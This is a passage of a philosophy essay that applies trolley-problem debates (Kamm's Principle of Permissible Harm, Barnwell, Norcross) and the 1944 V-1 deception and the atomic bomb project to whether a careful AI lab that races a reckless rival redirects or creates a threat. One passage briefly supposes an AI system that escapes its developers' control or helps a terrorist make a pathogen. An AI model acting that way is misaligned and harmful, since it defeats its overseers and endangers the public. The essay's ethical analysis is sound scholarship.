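This can't be the whole explanation of the trolley verdicts, because Kamm stipulates that the second trolley will save the five, and sending it still seems wrong. Perhaps we are applying a caution learned from cases where rescues do fail. The question hardly matters for AI labs. Whatever we conclude about the hammock case, the line between redirecting a threat and creating one isn't arbitrary for a lab, because no lab can be sure that its rival will stop.

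Barnwell instead thinks the constraint is against putting people "in the realm" of a threat when they were outside it. Roughly, a person is in the realm if the threat has already turned towards her, or could still turn towards her at a point where threats of that sort normally go one way or another. The workman on the side track is therefore in the realm until the trolley has passed the junction. The man in the hammock is outside it, because trolleys don't normally knock each other off the rails.

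To support this, he imagines a sorcerer who has locked 100 people in one cage and 96 in another. A bewitched lion will kill everyone in whichever cage it sees first. Steve turns the lion's head towards the 96 before it has seen anybody. Alex arrives when the lion is already inside the cage of 100, pulls it out and points it at the 96. Both save a net four lives by redirecting the same lion, but Barnwell finds Alex's act more objectionable because the 96 had by then escaped the danger. If he is right, the fact that a threat already exists isn't always enough, and how late the intervention comes can matter.

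Barnwell's constraint may permit the careful lab to build its system, because most of the people the system would endanger are already in the realm of dangerous AI and the lab doesn't bring them into it, but this depends heavily on what counts as normal. To explain why Harry may deflect the bomb onto Worcester, Barnwell has to say that hostile missiles are as likely as not to be deflected, so Worcester was in the realm all along. Trying to shoot down a missile is normal enough in war, but steering an atom bomb onto another of one's own cities is not. Barnwell seems to be using the verdict on Harry to decide what is normal, when what is normal should decide the verdict. He grants that the idea needs more work.

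Barnwell also offers a counterexample to Thomson's 1976 distinction. A crane operator can lower a section of a bridge onto the track so that the trolley slides down it, away from the five, but a workman is standing on the section. Barnwell doubts that most people would approve, although the operator only diverts an existing threat. The case is less damaging than it looks, because Thomson's later account can explain that reaction. The operator moves the workman into the trolley's path as well as moving the trolley, which is much like toppling a man off a footbridge.

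### What makes it the same threat?

The careful lab is like Harry if its system counts as the threat that was already coming, and like Irving if it doesn't. Thomson didn't expect precision here, but hoped that people's answers about the threat would at least match their answers about the act. They may match in trolley cases, but that doesn't help settle a disagreement about the act itself, because people who approve of the lab will see one threat and its critics will see two.

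The simplest answer is that a threat is a particular object, such as this trolley or that bomb. The careful lab's model is a different object from the rival's, so on this answer the lab creates a new threat. A lab that bought its rival's half-trained model and finished it more carefully would be working on the same object, so it would have a much better claim to be redirecting a threat. But some dangers don't consist of one lasting object. If firefighters steer a forest fire away from a town and towards a farm, they have redirected the fire, even though different trees are burning by the time it reaches the farm. AI development may be more like a fire than a trolley, since people and methods move from one lab to another.

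A defender of the lab may say that two threats are the same if they are the same kind of danger. On this view, dangerous AI is coming, and the lab affects only which dangerous AI it will be. But Harry and Irving both destroy Worcester with an atom bomb, and both threats in Kamm's case are trolleys. If being the same kind of danger were enough, Irving would merely be redirecting the danger of atom bombs. Anyone who thinks Irving acts wrongly needs a different test for when two threats are the same, and can't excuse the lab just by saying that dangerous AI is on its way.

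The remaining possibility is that a threat is a causal process. Foot later said the bystander's case is special because he diverts "a fatal sequence" rather than starting a new one. This account covers the forest fire. It also gives the lab its best argument, because a lab that draws money and researchers away from its rival has arguably diverted the sequence.

It is hard to keep the idea from covering everything. Irving drops his bomb because the Russians launched theirs, so his bomb is also part of a sequence that they began. To exclude it, we have to count only what would have hurt people if the agent had done nothing. That includes the Russian bomb but not Irving's, which would have stayed where it was.

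Someone could at least try to investigate whether an AI lab is redirecting an existing threat or creating a new one. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a system, and $2 billion of this would otherwise have gone into its rival's. Then a fifth of the spending was diverted from the existing threat, and the other $8 billion pays for something new. Even the diverted fifth protects people only if the rival can't replace it. A lab that mostly drains its rival has some claim to resemble Harry, but one that mostly brings new money and people into the field resembles Irving, however much it dislikes the race.

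Kamm considers a stricter proposal, which requires the one victim to stand in the same relation to the same threat as the five would have. This fits the cases so far, because the second trolley is a different threat, and the man on the footbridge stands in a different relation to the trolley, since he is moved into its path. But she concludes that it is too narrow, because it is sometimes permissible to save people even though a quite different danger then kills someone else.

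### What surveys can show

Much of this argument relies on what "most people" would say, which has been measured for the best-known cases. John Mikhail reported in 2007 that 90 per cent of a diverse group of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, and 92 per cent thought it wrong to perform the transplant. But the surgeon also uses his victim and cuts him open, so we can't tell from these figures how much it matters that he creates a new danger.

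In *How the Source, Inevitability and Means of Bringing About Harm Interact* (2011), Huebner, Hauser and Pettit describe five experiments on cases where someone harms a person as a means to a greater good. People judged the harm more permissible when it left the victim no worse off than he would have been anyway. In those cases, they judged it less permissible if the agent had to touch him. They also thought it less permissible to harm someone facing a mechanical threat than someone facing another sort of threat. The experiments don't directly compare redirecting a threat with introducing one, and they concern harm as a means, whereas the man in Two-Trolleys dies as a side effect. Thomson held that the source of a threat makes no difference to whether we may deflect it. But if people's verdicts depend on whether the source is a machine, a human being or nature, as the finding about mechanical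 threats suggests, their verdicts about trolleys may not carry over to a danger that comes from a competitor's decisions.

May (2014) reviewed the experiments and concluded that ordinary people often reason tacitly by rules that aren't only about consequences. Many of the factors that sway their judgments seem to affect how involved the agent is in bringing about the outcome. People would probably see Irving as more involved than Harry in the destruction of Worcester, since Irving supplies the bomb. This plausibly explains why his act seems worse, but the review doesn't establish it. The closest thing to direct evidence about a second trolley is Unger's report that most people condemned the collision that killed the man in the hammock.

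If a large survey confirmed that people judge new threats more harshly, it would support the claim that the verdict is widely shared, which matters because Thomson defended her exemption partly by its agreement with our verdicts. It wouldn't show that the verdict is correct. Cushman and Young (2011) ask whether patterns like these come from specifically moral thinking or from how people reason about minds and causes in general. If people condemn Irving mainly because his bomb stands out as the cause of the deaths, their reaction may depend less on a moral principle than philosophers assume. The principle could still be true, since it may matter morally who caused what, but we would need another reason to believe it, such as the danger of ending up with two disasters.

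Surveys can do more to weaken a verdict, by showing that it depends on something irrelevant. An article in the New Statesman (2025) describes an experiment that varied the name of the man on the footbridge. Some participants could push Tyrone Paton to save 100 members of the New York Philharmonic, and others could push Chip Ellsworth III to save 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Conservatives were equally willing to push either man, while liberals were more willing to push Chip. A company's name can probably affect people's judgments about an AI lab too, so a fair test would leave the companies out. Researchers could ask one group about deflecting the drifting fumes and another about running the machine with the lethal exhaust, and then tell both groups that the rescue might fail.

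## Moving the five and starting a rock slide

Sending a second trolley seems wrong even though it saves more people than it kills. A case from Kamm challenges the obvious explanation, that the rescuer creates a new threat. A trolley that nobody can turn is heading for five people sitting on a large swivel table, or lazy Susan. A bystander can rotate the table to move them out of the trolley's path, but their weight in the new spot dislodges rocks, which fall and kill someone else.

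Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the table. She also thinks the five may escape to the same spot by themselves, even if they know arriving there will start the slide. But Thomson's distributive exemption doesn't apply here, because it only lets us make an existing burden fall on fewer people, and the rocks, like the second trolley, were no danger to anyone beforehand.

If Kamm is right, a critic of the careful lab has to show both that the lab creates a new threat and that it does so in the wrong way.

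### The Principle of Permissible Harm

Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm is an attempt to say which ways are wrong. It concerns harm to innocent people who threaten nobody. The rough version in her 2013 lectures has four parts:

1. An act is permissible if the greater good, or a component of it, leads to the lesser harm.
2. An act is permissible if the lesser harm comes from means that have the greater good, or a component of it, as their noncausal flip side.
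3. An act is impermissible if mere means to the greater good directly cause the lesser harm.
4. An act is impermissible if mere means cause a harm that is itself a mere means to the greater good.

In these cases the greater good is that five people go on living, and the lesser harm is that one person dies. A component is a part of the greater good. When the table stops turning, the five have been safe for only an instant, which isn't enough to justify a death. But that instant is a component, because it is the first part of the years they can expect to live, and also a cause of the rest. Kamm adds that the bystander needs good reason to believe that the five will live long enough to justify the death.

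A mere means causes the good without being any part of it, like a bomb that knocks the trolley off course. A good is the noncausal flip side of an event when the event constitutes the good instead of causing it. For example, when the last guest leaves a party, her leaving just is the house becoming empty of guests. In the same way, if nothing else threatens the five, the trolley's moving away from them just is their becoming safe.

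Kamm (2016) points out in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression* that throwing the switch causes the rescue. But the rescue is the flip side of the trolley's movement, and the moving trolley also kills the one. So to apply the principle, we find what kills the one and ask how it is related to the rescue.

On the ordinary track, the trolley kills the workman by moving away from the five. Its moving away is the same thing as their being safe, so the second clause allows the bystander to turn it. On the turntable, the rocks fall because the five have reached safety. Their being there is a component of the good, so the first clause applies. The second trolley kills a man on its way to knocking the first one aside. The first trolley's departure amounts to the five being safe, but the second trolley's approach only causes that departure. The approach is therefore a mere means that kills directly,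 and the third clause forbids it, along with the bomb and the hospital's deadly gas. On the footbridge, someone topples a man so that his body will stop the trolley. Toppling him and his being hit are both mere means, so the case falls under the fourth clause.

*In Search of the Deep Structure of Morality* (Voorhoeve 2009), an interview with Kamm, gives a simpler approximation: we may do a greater good even if a lesser harm comes of it, but we may not do harm in order to bring about good. This leaves out the cases that matter most for AI, such as sending in the second trolley, which nobody does in order to run a man over.

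### Harm through something already there

The word "directly" in the third clause allows an exception, which is why Kamm was more lenient about a second trolley that hits nobody but shakes some rocks loose. She counts a harm as direct if the thing the rescuer introduces does the harm itself, however many steps that takes, and as indirect if it only disturbs something that was there anyway. Suppose a gas that is harmless in itself will cure five patients, but releasing it will move the air in the hospital and carry deadly germs from a closet to a sixth patient. Kamm suspects that releasing the gas is permissible.

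Woollard (2008), in *Intricate Ethics and Inviolability*, discusses a subtler pair of Kamm's examples. In the first, someone is driving five people to hospital, and the vibrations bring down rocks beside the road, which kill a bystander. Kamm allows this. In the second, the road is made of loosely packed rocks, and the car dislodges the rocks it is driving on, which kill a bystander. Kamm forbids this, presumably because the driver is using those rocks to get to the hospital, and Kamm counts harm from whatever we use as direct. Woollard reasonably suspects that many readers won't have strong enough intuitions to distinguish the two cases.

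Kamm has since found a deeper problem. In her earlier cases, the good itself caused a death only through rocks or germs that were already in the area. To test the good on its own, she imagines six people in cramped quarters. If five of them recover and breathe normally, their chests will press on the sixth person's chest and stop him from breathing. If curing the five is still permissible, the principle is safe. If it isn't, then perhaps the good may cause a death only through something that was already there, which is the same condition the exception places on mere means. The contrast between the good and the means to it might then make no moral difference, and Kamm mentions an "Independent Intermediary Principle" as a possible replacement.

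She leaves the question open. The replacement would be no more favorable to a careful lab, because the lab itself introduces the system that might kill people.

### Why the route to a death might matter

A principle that fits our verdicts may still be arbitrary, since the victim dies whether the rocks or the second trolley hits them. Kamm suggests that permissible harm substitutes some people for others, while impermissible harm subordinates some to others. The workman takes the place the five would have had, whereas the man on the footbridge is used as a tool for their benefit.

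Setting off a bomb less obviously subordinates anyone, because the victim isn't needed to save the five. Kamm says that we would ordinarily choose not killing a person over setting off a bomb. If we set it off because it will save five people, we let the five "transmit their value to the bomb", and the victim comes second to a mere device.

Norcross (2008), in *Off Her Trolley?*, attacks an earlier version of this argument, in which a trolley is heading for a tool that could save many lives. Kamm says we may not turn the trolley onto one person to protect the tool. Norcross replies that if the many people make the tool more important, the one person makes it less important, since we would happily save the tool if he weren't on the other track. In Norcross's view, the one person affects the tool's importance as much as anyone else does, and is just unlucky to be outnumbered. Woollard asks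 why a means should subordinate its victim only if it kills directly. The five patients' lives are the whole reason for releasing the gas, whether the gas kills the sixth patient or blows germs towards him. According to Woollard, Kamm notes that the idea may not justify the details of her principle. In the interview with Voorhoeve, Kamm asks of a still earlier answer, "What does this amount to?"

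These objections seem sound, but we have a more practical reason to care about the route. A harm that comes from the good can't happen until the good has at least begun. If the table jams, the five die, but no rocks fall and nobody else is killed. The turntable and the ordinary switch both have this advantage over the second trolley.

This supports the main part of the principle but not the exception for indirect harm. The harmless gas could spread the germs and cure nobody, so that exception would need some other defence.

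### Loops, tractors and life support

In Thomson's loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and only the large man's body will stop the trolley. This looks like a counterexample to the fourth clause, because his being hit is as necessary to the rescue as it is in the footbridge case. Yet Kamm agrees with Thomson that the bystander may turn the trolley. She argues that turning it removes the threat the five originally faced. The only danger left is one that the turning created, and if we set that aside, the five are free of everything that was going to kill them. The man's being hit keeps them that way, so it sustains a good that toppling the man from the footbridge would have to produce.

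She also denies that the bystander must intend to hit the man. *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) describes her comparison to a party. The hosts want to have fun but wouldn't hold the party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help. They hold the party because the guests will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Kamm thinks the bystander likewise turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. The bystander may not give the trolley an extra push just to make sure it hits the man.

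Liao finds the story about the party plausible but not the story about the loop. The bystander wants the trolley not to hit the five at all. He has no special interest in stopping it from hitting them from the front, since it would kill them just as surely from behind. The fact that he makes no extra effort to hit the man doesn't prove his innocence either. If a guest asks us to pass the nuts, and we do so knowing that he is our mortal enemy and deathly allergic to them, we intend to kill him even though we did only what good manners required. Liao seems right about both points. He concludes only that Kamm hasn't explained why turning the trolley is permissible, not that turning it is wrong.

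In a related case, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. Turning the trolley will send it into a person whose body stops the tractor. Kamm thinks this may be wrong even if turning it in the loop case is permissible, because the tractor was coming anyway and the five aren't safe until the person has been killed and the tractor stopped.

But a small change to the tractor case shows that the principle as she wrote it is too strict, as she admits. Suppose the trolley still kills someone when it turns, but the death does nothing to save the five, and the tractor stops because the trolley runs over a switch. Turning the trolley now seems permissible. Yet its moving away from the five doesn't amount to their being safe, or even to part of their being safe, because the tractor is still going to kill them until the trolley reaches the switch. She suggests that it may be enough for the trolley's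 departure to amount to removing one threat, provided that innocent means deal with the others.

The principle is also too lenient in another of Kamm's cases. A trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it towards one person, or towards a life support machine that he owns and that is keeping five other people alive, though he has no duty to provide it. Kamm thinks he should let the trolley disconnect the machine, even though turning it towards the one person would leave four more people alive. The five have no right to his continued help, so they would have no complaint if it ended, whereas the one would have a complaint about being run over. A greater good therefore counts only if someone would have a complaint about not getting it.

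This last amendment matters to AI companies, which usually hope their systems will do more than prevent a disaster. People would have a complaint if a rival's system killed them, but probably not if nobody invented a new medicine for them. So on Kamm's view, a careful lab could weigh the deaths it expects to prevent against the deaths it risks causing, but it couldn't also count new medicines in its favor.

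### Norcross's objections

Norcross, a consequentialist, thinks the whole enterprise resembles ancient astronomy, which added new spheres and epicycles to fit every awkward observation. He was writing about the earlier, longer version of the principle in Kamm's book *Intricate Ethics* (2007), but most of his objections apply to the later version.

He first points out that, on several widely accepted theories of causation, turning the trolley simply causes the five to be saved. He then asks why, if we may say that "in this context" the trolley's departure amounts to their safety, we can't say the same about a transplant. Suppose a machine that can't be stopped once started removes the young man's organs and is guaranteed to put them into the five patients. Perhaps removing the organs would then be the same thing as curing the five.

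The question about the machine has a good answer, which is that a guaranteed effect is still an effect. After the organs are taken out of the young man's body, the five patients are as ill as before until something more happens to them, whereas the five in the trolley case are free of the trolley as soon as it has left. The point about theories of causation is harder to dismiss, but Kamm could restate her contrast as one between a harm that can occur without the rescue and one that can't.

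Norcross next objects to how Kamm divides up threats in the loop. If being hit from the front and being hit from behind are different problems, being hit at different speeds might be too. Suppose a large man is about to cross the track ahead of the trolley. Speeding up the trolley would make it hit him and stop before it reached the five. This would remove the danger of their being hit at the old speed, so Kamm's reasoning about the loop seems to allow it. In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) answers that speeding up the trolley helps the five only by making it hit the man, whereas turning it at least gets it off its original course. That deals with Norcross's example, but Liao's objection remains.

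Norcross's most memorable case adds a tractor. Suppose first that in the ordinary trolley case, the trolley severs the workman's head, which rolls down a slope. Nobody would say this makes it wrong to turn the trolley. Now suppose a tractor is also coming, and the rolling head will stop it. Norcross says that if turning the trolley is wrong in this version, then we may decapitate someone only if the decapitation does no good.

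The paradox is weaker than it looks. If a tractor appeared and there were no slope for the head to roll down, turning the trolley would kill the workman for nothing, because the tractor would kill the five anyway. So the tractor's arrival can certainly make it wrong to turn the trolley. We have to decide whether the usefulness of the man's death can make it right again, and it isn't absurd to say that it can't.

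Norcross also doubts Kamm's evidence. Kamm prefers close study of her own judgments to surveys, but Norcross says he has found nobody who shares some of the judgments her argument needs. In one of her cases, a bystander has already turned a trolley from five people towards three, and could now turn it again towards one, whom it couldn't have reached in a single turn. According to Norcross, Kamm says the bystander may not do this, while everyone Norcross asked thought he obviously may. Even responses to the standard cases vary with the order in which Norcross presents them to his students. When he asks about the trolley first, more than 95 per cent would turn it and about 85 per cent then reject the transplant. When he asks about the transplant first, far fewer would turn the trolley.

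These objections rest on the complaint that Kamm cares more about causal mechanisms than about people. Kamm replies that she doesn't count the links in a causal chain, and that what matters is whether the good requires the harm, which can differ from what actually happens. This only partly answers the complaint, and the distinction between the two roads does seem to be about mechanisms for their own sake. But a person near a bomb, like a person near a dangerous AI system, has an ordinary reason to care whether it can kill him without saving anybody.

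### If only one lab can be first

Kamm's lectures are about trolleys and hospitals, so applying her principle to a careful lab extends it to a case she doesn't discuss. Here the lab's own system might do the killing. Whether it displaced the rival's system through the market, by force or through the law, it would cause the rescue without being part of it. It looks like a mere means, and the third clause forbids it for the same reason it forbids the bomb.

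The lab's defender can reply that if only one lab can be first, the careful lab's being first just is the rival's not being first. When Ann wins a race, Ben's failure to win isn't a later effect of her victory. On this view, the rival's defeat is the noncausal flip side of the careful lab's success, so the lab's case falls under the second clause, as the trolley case does.

This is true of Ann and Ben, but losing doesn't stop Ben from finishing the race. People are safer if the rival never runs its dangerous system, not merely because it came second. Whether it runs the system depends on whether its investors lose confidence, its managers change their plans or somebody forces it to stop. Those would all be effects of the careful lab's victory.

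Kamm resists a similar argument about taxes. Guido Pincione suggests that the rescue of poor people from a recession might be the flip side of a law granting them subsidies. Her principle could then allow the law even though it also taxes the rich. Kamm answers that the law is not itself the greater good, because people are better off only when they have the money, and the law causes them to get it. First place in the AI race is like the subsidy law in that it is not itself the greater good. The defender could insist that the good is the rival's not being first, but that would be like saying the bystander only wants to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front.

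The reply does much better if the danger comes entirely from dominance, meaning that whichever system is first will control everything that matters and any later system will be harmless. Keeping the rival from being first would then remove the threat from its system. If the careful lab went on to harm people, it would do so from the position it had denied the rival. Dominance would be rather like the trolley, a danger that somebody will face whatever happens, and the lab would have made that danger smaller.

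But many of the dangers people fear from AI don't depend on a system being first. A system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, or that escapes its developers' control, could kill as many people if it were the second of its kind. For these dangers the flip side doesn't help, even if there is only one first place, because the danger comes from the system's abilities and not from the lab's rank in the race.

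Tan's formula assumes that there is a single place to take, which is also doubtful. A developer that comes second and keeps a quarter of the market is still running its system. Only the companies' track record can show whether any lab has stood down because another got ahead.

Suppose there really is only one place to fill, because just one computing centre in the world is large enough to train the dangerous system and whoever rents it shuts everyone else out. The careful lab's occupying the centre would then amount to the rival's not using it, which is close to what the defender needs. But the lab could keep the rival out by using the centre for weather forecasts, so the flip side would justify renting the centre but not building the system. To justify building it, the lab would need a place that it could fill only with a dangerous system, such as a sole government licence that lapsed unless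 the holder built one.

Even then, the danger would start too early. The workman is in no danger from the trolley until it leaves the five, and the rocks don't move until the five have reached safety. But a lab has to train and test its system before it can win the race. If this takes two years, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each, people bear a risk of about 2 per cent before anybody is safer, and they bear it even if the rival wins. Kamm considers a version of her case in which there is no table, and the bystander has to bring one in and put it under the five. If the table crushed someone while the bystander was wheeling it into place, that death wouldn't result from the five being safe. Similarly, the harm a lab might do during the race wouldn't result from anybody being safer.

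The principle would excuse some harms that come with displacement. If the rival shut down its system, its employees might lose their jobs and its customers might lose a product they relied on. The careful lab's critics have never worried much about these losses, but they are the real counterpart of the harm in the turntable case. They would result from the dangerous system not running, just as the rock slide results from the five being safe.

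### Speeding up other labs

The critics do worry that a careful lab's success can lead other developers to work faster and less carefully, and the exception for indirect harm might cover this. If one of those developers' systems then kills people, the careful lab has disturbed something that was already there, much as the harmless gas disturbs the germs. Kamm's principle doesn't clearly forbid this, so a lab whose own system was safe could have a defence even if it had sped up the race.

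The defence doesn't apply if someone steals the lab's model and uses it in an attack. The harm is then direct, however many people have passed the model on, because the lab introduced the thing that does the damage. The same is presumably true if another developer builds a dangerous system out of a model that the lab has released. The defence also doesn't apply if the lab pays for its own work with money from an investment boom that its products set off, because the boom is then one of its means. The lab is like a driver who drives on the loose rocks, and on Kamm's view it can't treat the harm they do as if it had only disturbed them at the side of the road.

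Indirect harm must also be smaller than the good that justifies it. A lab that made five other developers more reckless to restrain one would probably fail this condition. If it spurred on the rival itself, it would hasten the threat it meant to prevent, like someone speeding up the trolley while the five are still on the track.

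## Two wartime decisions: steering the flying bombs and building the atomic bomb

In the summer of 1944, Britain had a chance to do roughly what Harry does when he deflects the Russian bomb from New York onto Worcester. The United States, meanwhile, was acting more like Irving, building a terrible weapon in answer to one it believed an enemy was building. The people who made these decisions had to guess what the enemy would do, whereas the bystander at the switch can see both tracks.

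### False reports about the flying bombs

Germany began launching V-1s, pilotless flying bombs, at London in June 1944. The guidance system was crude, and German engineers needed to know where the bombs were landing so they could correct the aim. They asked their spies in London, who were working for the British. MI5, the British security service, says it turned 120 German agents into double agents during the war.

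Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, reconstructs what happened next from Cabinet papers. The British assumed the Germans were aiming at Charing Cross, in central London. Most of the bombs were falling short, and their average point of impact was in Dulwich, about four miles to the south-east. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee for home defence, proposed that the agents make the Germans think the bombs were flying too far. The Germans would then shorten the range, and the bombs would land even further out, where fewer people lived.

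The agents could do this without inventing any explosions. *Double cross*, a 2019 statistical study of the later V-2 rockets, quotes an explanation by R. V. Jones, a scientist in British intelligence. German aerial photographs might show where a bomb had landed but not when. So the agents could report the real locations of bombs that had flown further than usual, but with the times of bombs that had fallen short. A German engineer who matched the times to his launches would conclude that his short bombs were reaching north-west London.

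Duncan Sandys, who led the Cabinet's committee on defence against the V-weapons, reported estimates that moving the average point of impact six miles further south-east would save about 1,600 lives a month, while moving it to Charing Cross would add about 500 deaths a month.

The people living south-east of Dulwich would bear the added risk. Burri points out that the poorer working classes lived in south London, while most politicians lived north of the river and worked in Whitehall, which the plan would protect.

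### What the ministers decided

The military chiefs approved the plan for the time being but asked ministers to confirm it. On 28 July, with Churchill absent, the War Cabinet refused. Ministers said it was not for the government to authorise a plan that would increase casualties in parts of south London, and that their position would be "indefensible" if this became public. Sefton Delmer, who worked for British intelligence, later wrote that the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison, had asked who they were "to act as God". The ministers told the deception staff to confuse the Germans instead.

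Stewart replied that this was impossible, because the Germans would work out an average from whatever the agents told them. As a compromise, he suggested keeping the bombs falling where they already fell. On 15 August, with Churchill present, the War Cabinet told the staff to stop the Germans from shifting their aim to the north-west. It also let the staff strengthen, "within limits", the German belief that the range was long enough. Burri can't tell whether the staff took this as permission for the compromise or for the original plan. They didn't want to ask again. In January 1945 General Ismay, one of Churchill's senior military advisers, wrote that the chiefs had burnt their fingers by bringing ministers into the business.

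Edmonds (2014), in *Would You Kill the Fat Man?*, gives a simpler account in which Morrison objected and Churchill prevailed. He also reports a scientific adviser's estimate that the deception may have saved as many as 10,000 lives, though he notes that historians disagree about whether it worked. The estimate looks high even on the government's own figures. The best and worst outcomes in Sandys's report differed by 2,100 lives a month, or about 6,300 over three months, and the main V-1 attack was shorter than that.

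The true figure may be close to zero. Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, mapped the 2,420 V-1s that hit the London region and concluded that the deception did not significantly change where they fell. German missile officers said they never changed their aiming points. Burri reads the evidence differently, because one of her sources puts the final average point of impact in Beckenham, eight miles south-east of Charing Cross, which would suggest that the impacts shifted. Evans and Delaney put that average only about two miles from the centre of the old County of London. Their map is probably the better evidence, since they built it from records of where the bombs fell.

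British intelligence made a similar claim about the V-2s, that it had shifted where the rockets landed eastwards out of London at about two miles a week. *Double cross* found that the Germans were almost certainly fooled, but that the deception made little or no difference because the rockets scattered over an area about 60 kilometres across.

The attempt to steer the flying bombs, the best-known real case of redirecting a threat, may have redirected very little. If so, the bombs that hit Beckenham would have fallen there anyway, and the attempt left its residents no worse off.

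### Moving a risk instead of a death

Philosophers have often described this case as a trolley problem with bombs. Burri shows that one such account, given by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover in 1977, misdescribes the government's choice. According to Burri, Glover supposed that the bombs were hitting central London and that the government could either leave them on course or divert them south, and he took Morrison to be objecting to acts as opposed to omissions. In fact, the bombs were already falling short, and the agents had to report something or lose the Germans' trust. The government would be sending its agents detailed instructions whatever it chose.

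Fischer and Ravizza thought that the doctrine of double effect might explain the disagreement. Another version of their argument fits the facts better. The agents needed some bombs to land in north-west London to persuade the Germans that bombs were reaching it, and such bombs usually killed somebody. But, as Burri replies, the agents only reported explosions that had already happened. Nobody aimed a bomb at north-west London to give them something to report.

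A more important difference from the trolley case is that the government was moving risks from some people to others. About 6.5 million people lived in the London region in 1944, going by Evans and Delaney's population figures, and Edmonds puts the V-1 death toll at about 6,000. The average Londoner therefore had roughly a one in a thousand chance of being killed by a V-1. The workman on the side track is certain to die if the bystander throws the switch, so he has a much stronger complaint than someone whose small risk increases.

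Still, a small risk to each of a great many people adds up to deaths. The ministers could be almost certain that the plan would kill some people in the outer suburbs who would otherwise have lived, even though they couldn't know which people. Burri doubts that not knowing who would die helps justify the plan, because stabbing someone hidden behind a curtain is no better than stabbing someone you can see.

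With the flying bombs, deaths were nearly certain, but nobody knew who the victims would be. The careful lab's system will probably kill nobody, but if it does cause a catastrophe, the dead may include almost everyone. The lab can truthfully say that it doesn't expect anybody to die, which the ministers could not have said. However, it hasn't chosen a smaller group to bear the danger, which was the reason for moving the bombs.

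### What a government may ask of people

Burri thinks the ministers had a real moral reason to hesitate, because a government owes equal protection to all its citizens. It may still sometimes raise one person's risk to lower another's. Britain, for example, put barrage balloons and anti-aircraft guns in the countryside to bring the V-1s down before they reached London. Burri calls this a reasonable demand on country people's solidarity, since it exposed them to some danger though they remained much safer than Londoners. But moving the bombs to the outer suburbs would have picked out one group to take the worst of the attack, and Burri says this asked "for their sacrifice".

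Stewart's compromise also left one group to suffer most, but nobody would have been worse off than if the government had stayed out. Burri, drawing on Kamm, thinks this counts in its favour. The ministers' plan to confuse the Germans only seemed fairer. As Burri (2016) points out in *London under attack*, it would have made it hard to predict who would suffer most without protecting everyone equally.

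She thinks the government could have been right to move the bombs, given how many lives were at stake. But she adds the condition that anyone who redirects a threat must then work as hard to stop it as they should have if they had left it alone. Otherwise they have put the few in danger partly to save themselves trouble. Residents of south London suspected the government of this, and in February 1945 Churchill complained that the Air Ministry would be trying harder if the bombs were falling on Whitehall.

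The condition seems right, and it applies to AI labs even if they are only redirecting a danger. A lab that overtook a reckless rival and then relaxed its own precautions because the situation looked less frightening would be lowering its costs by making other people less safe.

The case's implications for authority are less obvious. If a private company had controlled the double agents and quietly steered the bombs away from its own offices and towards Beckenham, most people would think this worse than the same decision by the Cabinet, even if it saved as many lives. Unlike a company, the Cabinet answered through Parliament to the people it was endangering, and it had the standing to ask citizens to share a burden, as it did with the balloons.

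Thomson's bystander has no official standing either, and she may still turn the trolley. But she has only seconds to decide, so she can't ask anyone. The V-1 attack went on for months, and the deception staff had time to consult ministers even during a war. Building an AI system takes longer still, and a lab that has years to seek public approval can't claim that it had no time to ask.

Public authorities don't always act openly. The government couldn't tell Londoners about the deception without also telling the Germans, and officials preferred to keep ministers out of it. *Why moral theorizing needs real cases* (Burri, 2020) defends the use of invented cases but grants that critics who call them irrelevant to practice have a point. The trolley problem leaves out the government's role and the need to explain to the people harmed why someone else made the decision.

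### A bomb to answer a German bomb

The atomic bomb began with the fear that Germany might build one. German chemists had split the uranium atom in Berlin at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs. The letter also mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

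In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, sent the British government a memorandum that showed how an atomic bomb might work. They estimated it would need only a kilogram or so of a rare form of uranium. They had no information that anyone in Germany had the same idea, but they thought it quite conceivable that Germany was already working on a bomb, because the underlying science was published. They also expected the bomb to kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They recommended building it anyway, because no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and the best reply would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon.

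This is a weaker claim than the careful lab's, since an Allied bomb could at best have deterred Germany from using its own bomb, not eliminated it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the project from Liverpool, started from the same idea. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*, he wrote that he had never imagined the Allies using the weapon, even against Germany. He had also come to think the reasoning was faulty, because Hitler would probably have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker, whatever happened to Germany in return.

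The Allies had only thin evidence of a German bomb project when they started their own. It showed that Germany had the scientists, some uranium and a government that would use the bomb, but not that Germany was building one. In 1940 that was probably enough to justify research, because the Allies had little chance of finding out more and the consequences of being wrong were enormous. It is harder to say that it justified everything that followed.

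The earlier example of two AI labs, in which the rival's system carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and the careful lab's 5 per cent, can show how much depends on such evidence. This time, let *q* be the probability that the rival would build its system if the careful lab stood aside. The risk from standing aside is 0.2*q*. If building is certain to displace the rival, the risk from building is 0.05, so building lowers the total only when *q* is above 25 per cent. If the chance of displacement is only half, the risk from building is

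0.05 + 0.095*q*,

and *q* has to be above about 48 per cent. A lab with a much safer system than its rival's can therefore still make things worse if there is a good chance that the rival would never have built anything.

A builder also has to keep checking *q*, because it changes. In 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and kept their research small. That year the American army took over its country's bomb project and began building on an industrial scale. The Allies spent most of the project's money after the threat had started to shrink, though they didn't know it.

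### What the Allies found, and who left

In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German nuclear physicist. The papers showed that Germany was still doing fairly small experiments and was far from building a bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, later said he told an army officer that the Americans would not need to use their own bomb now, and that the officer answered that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

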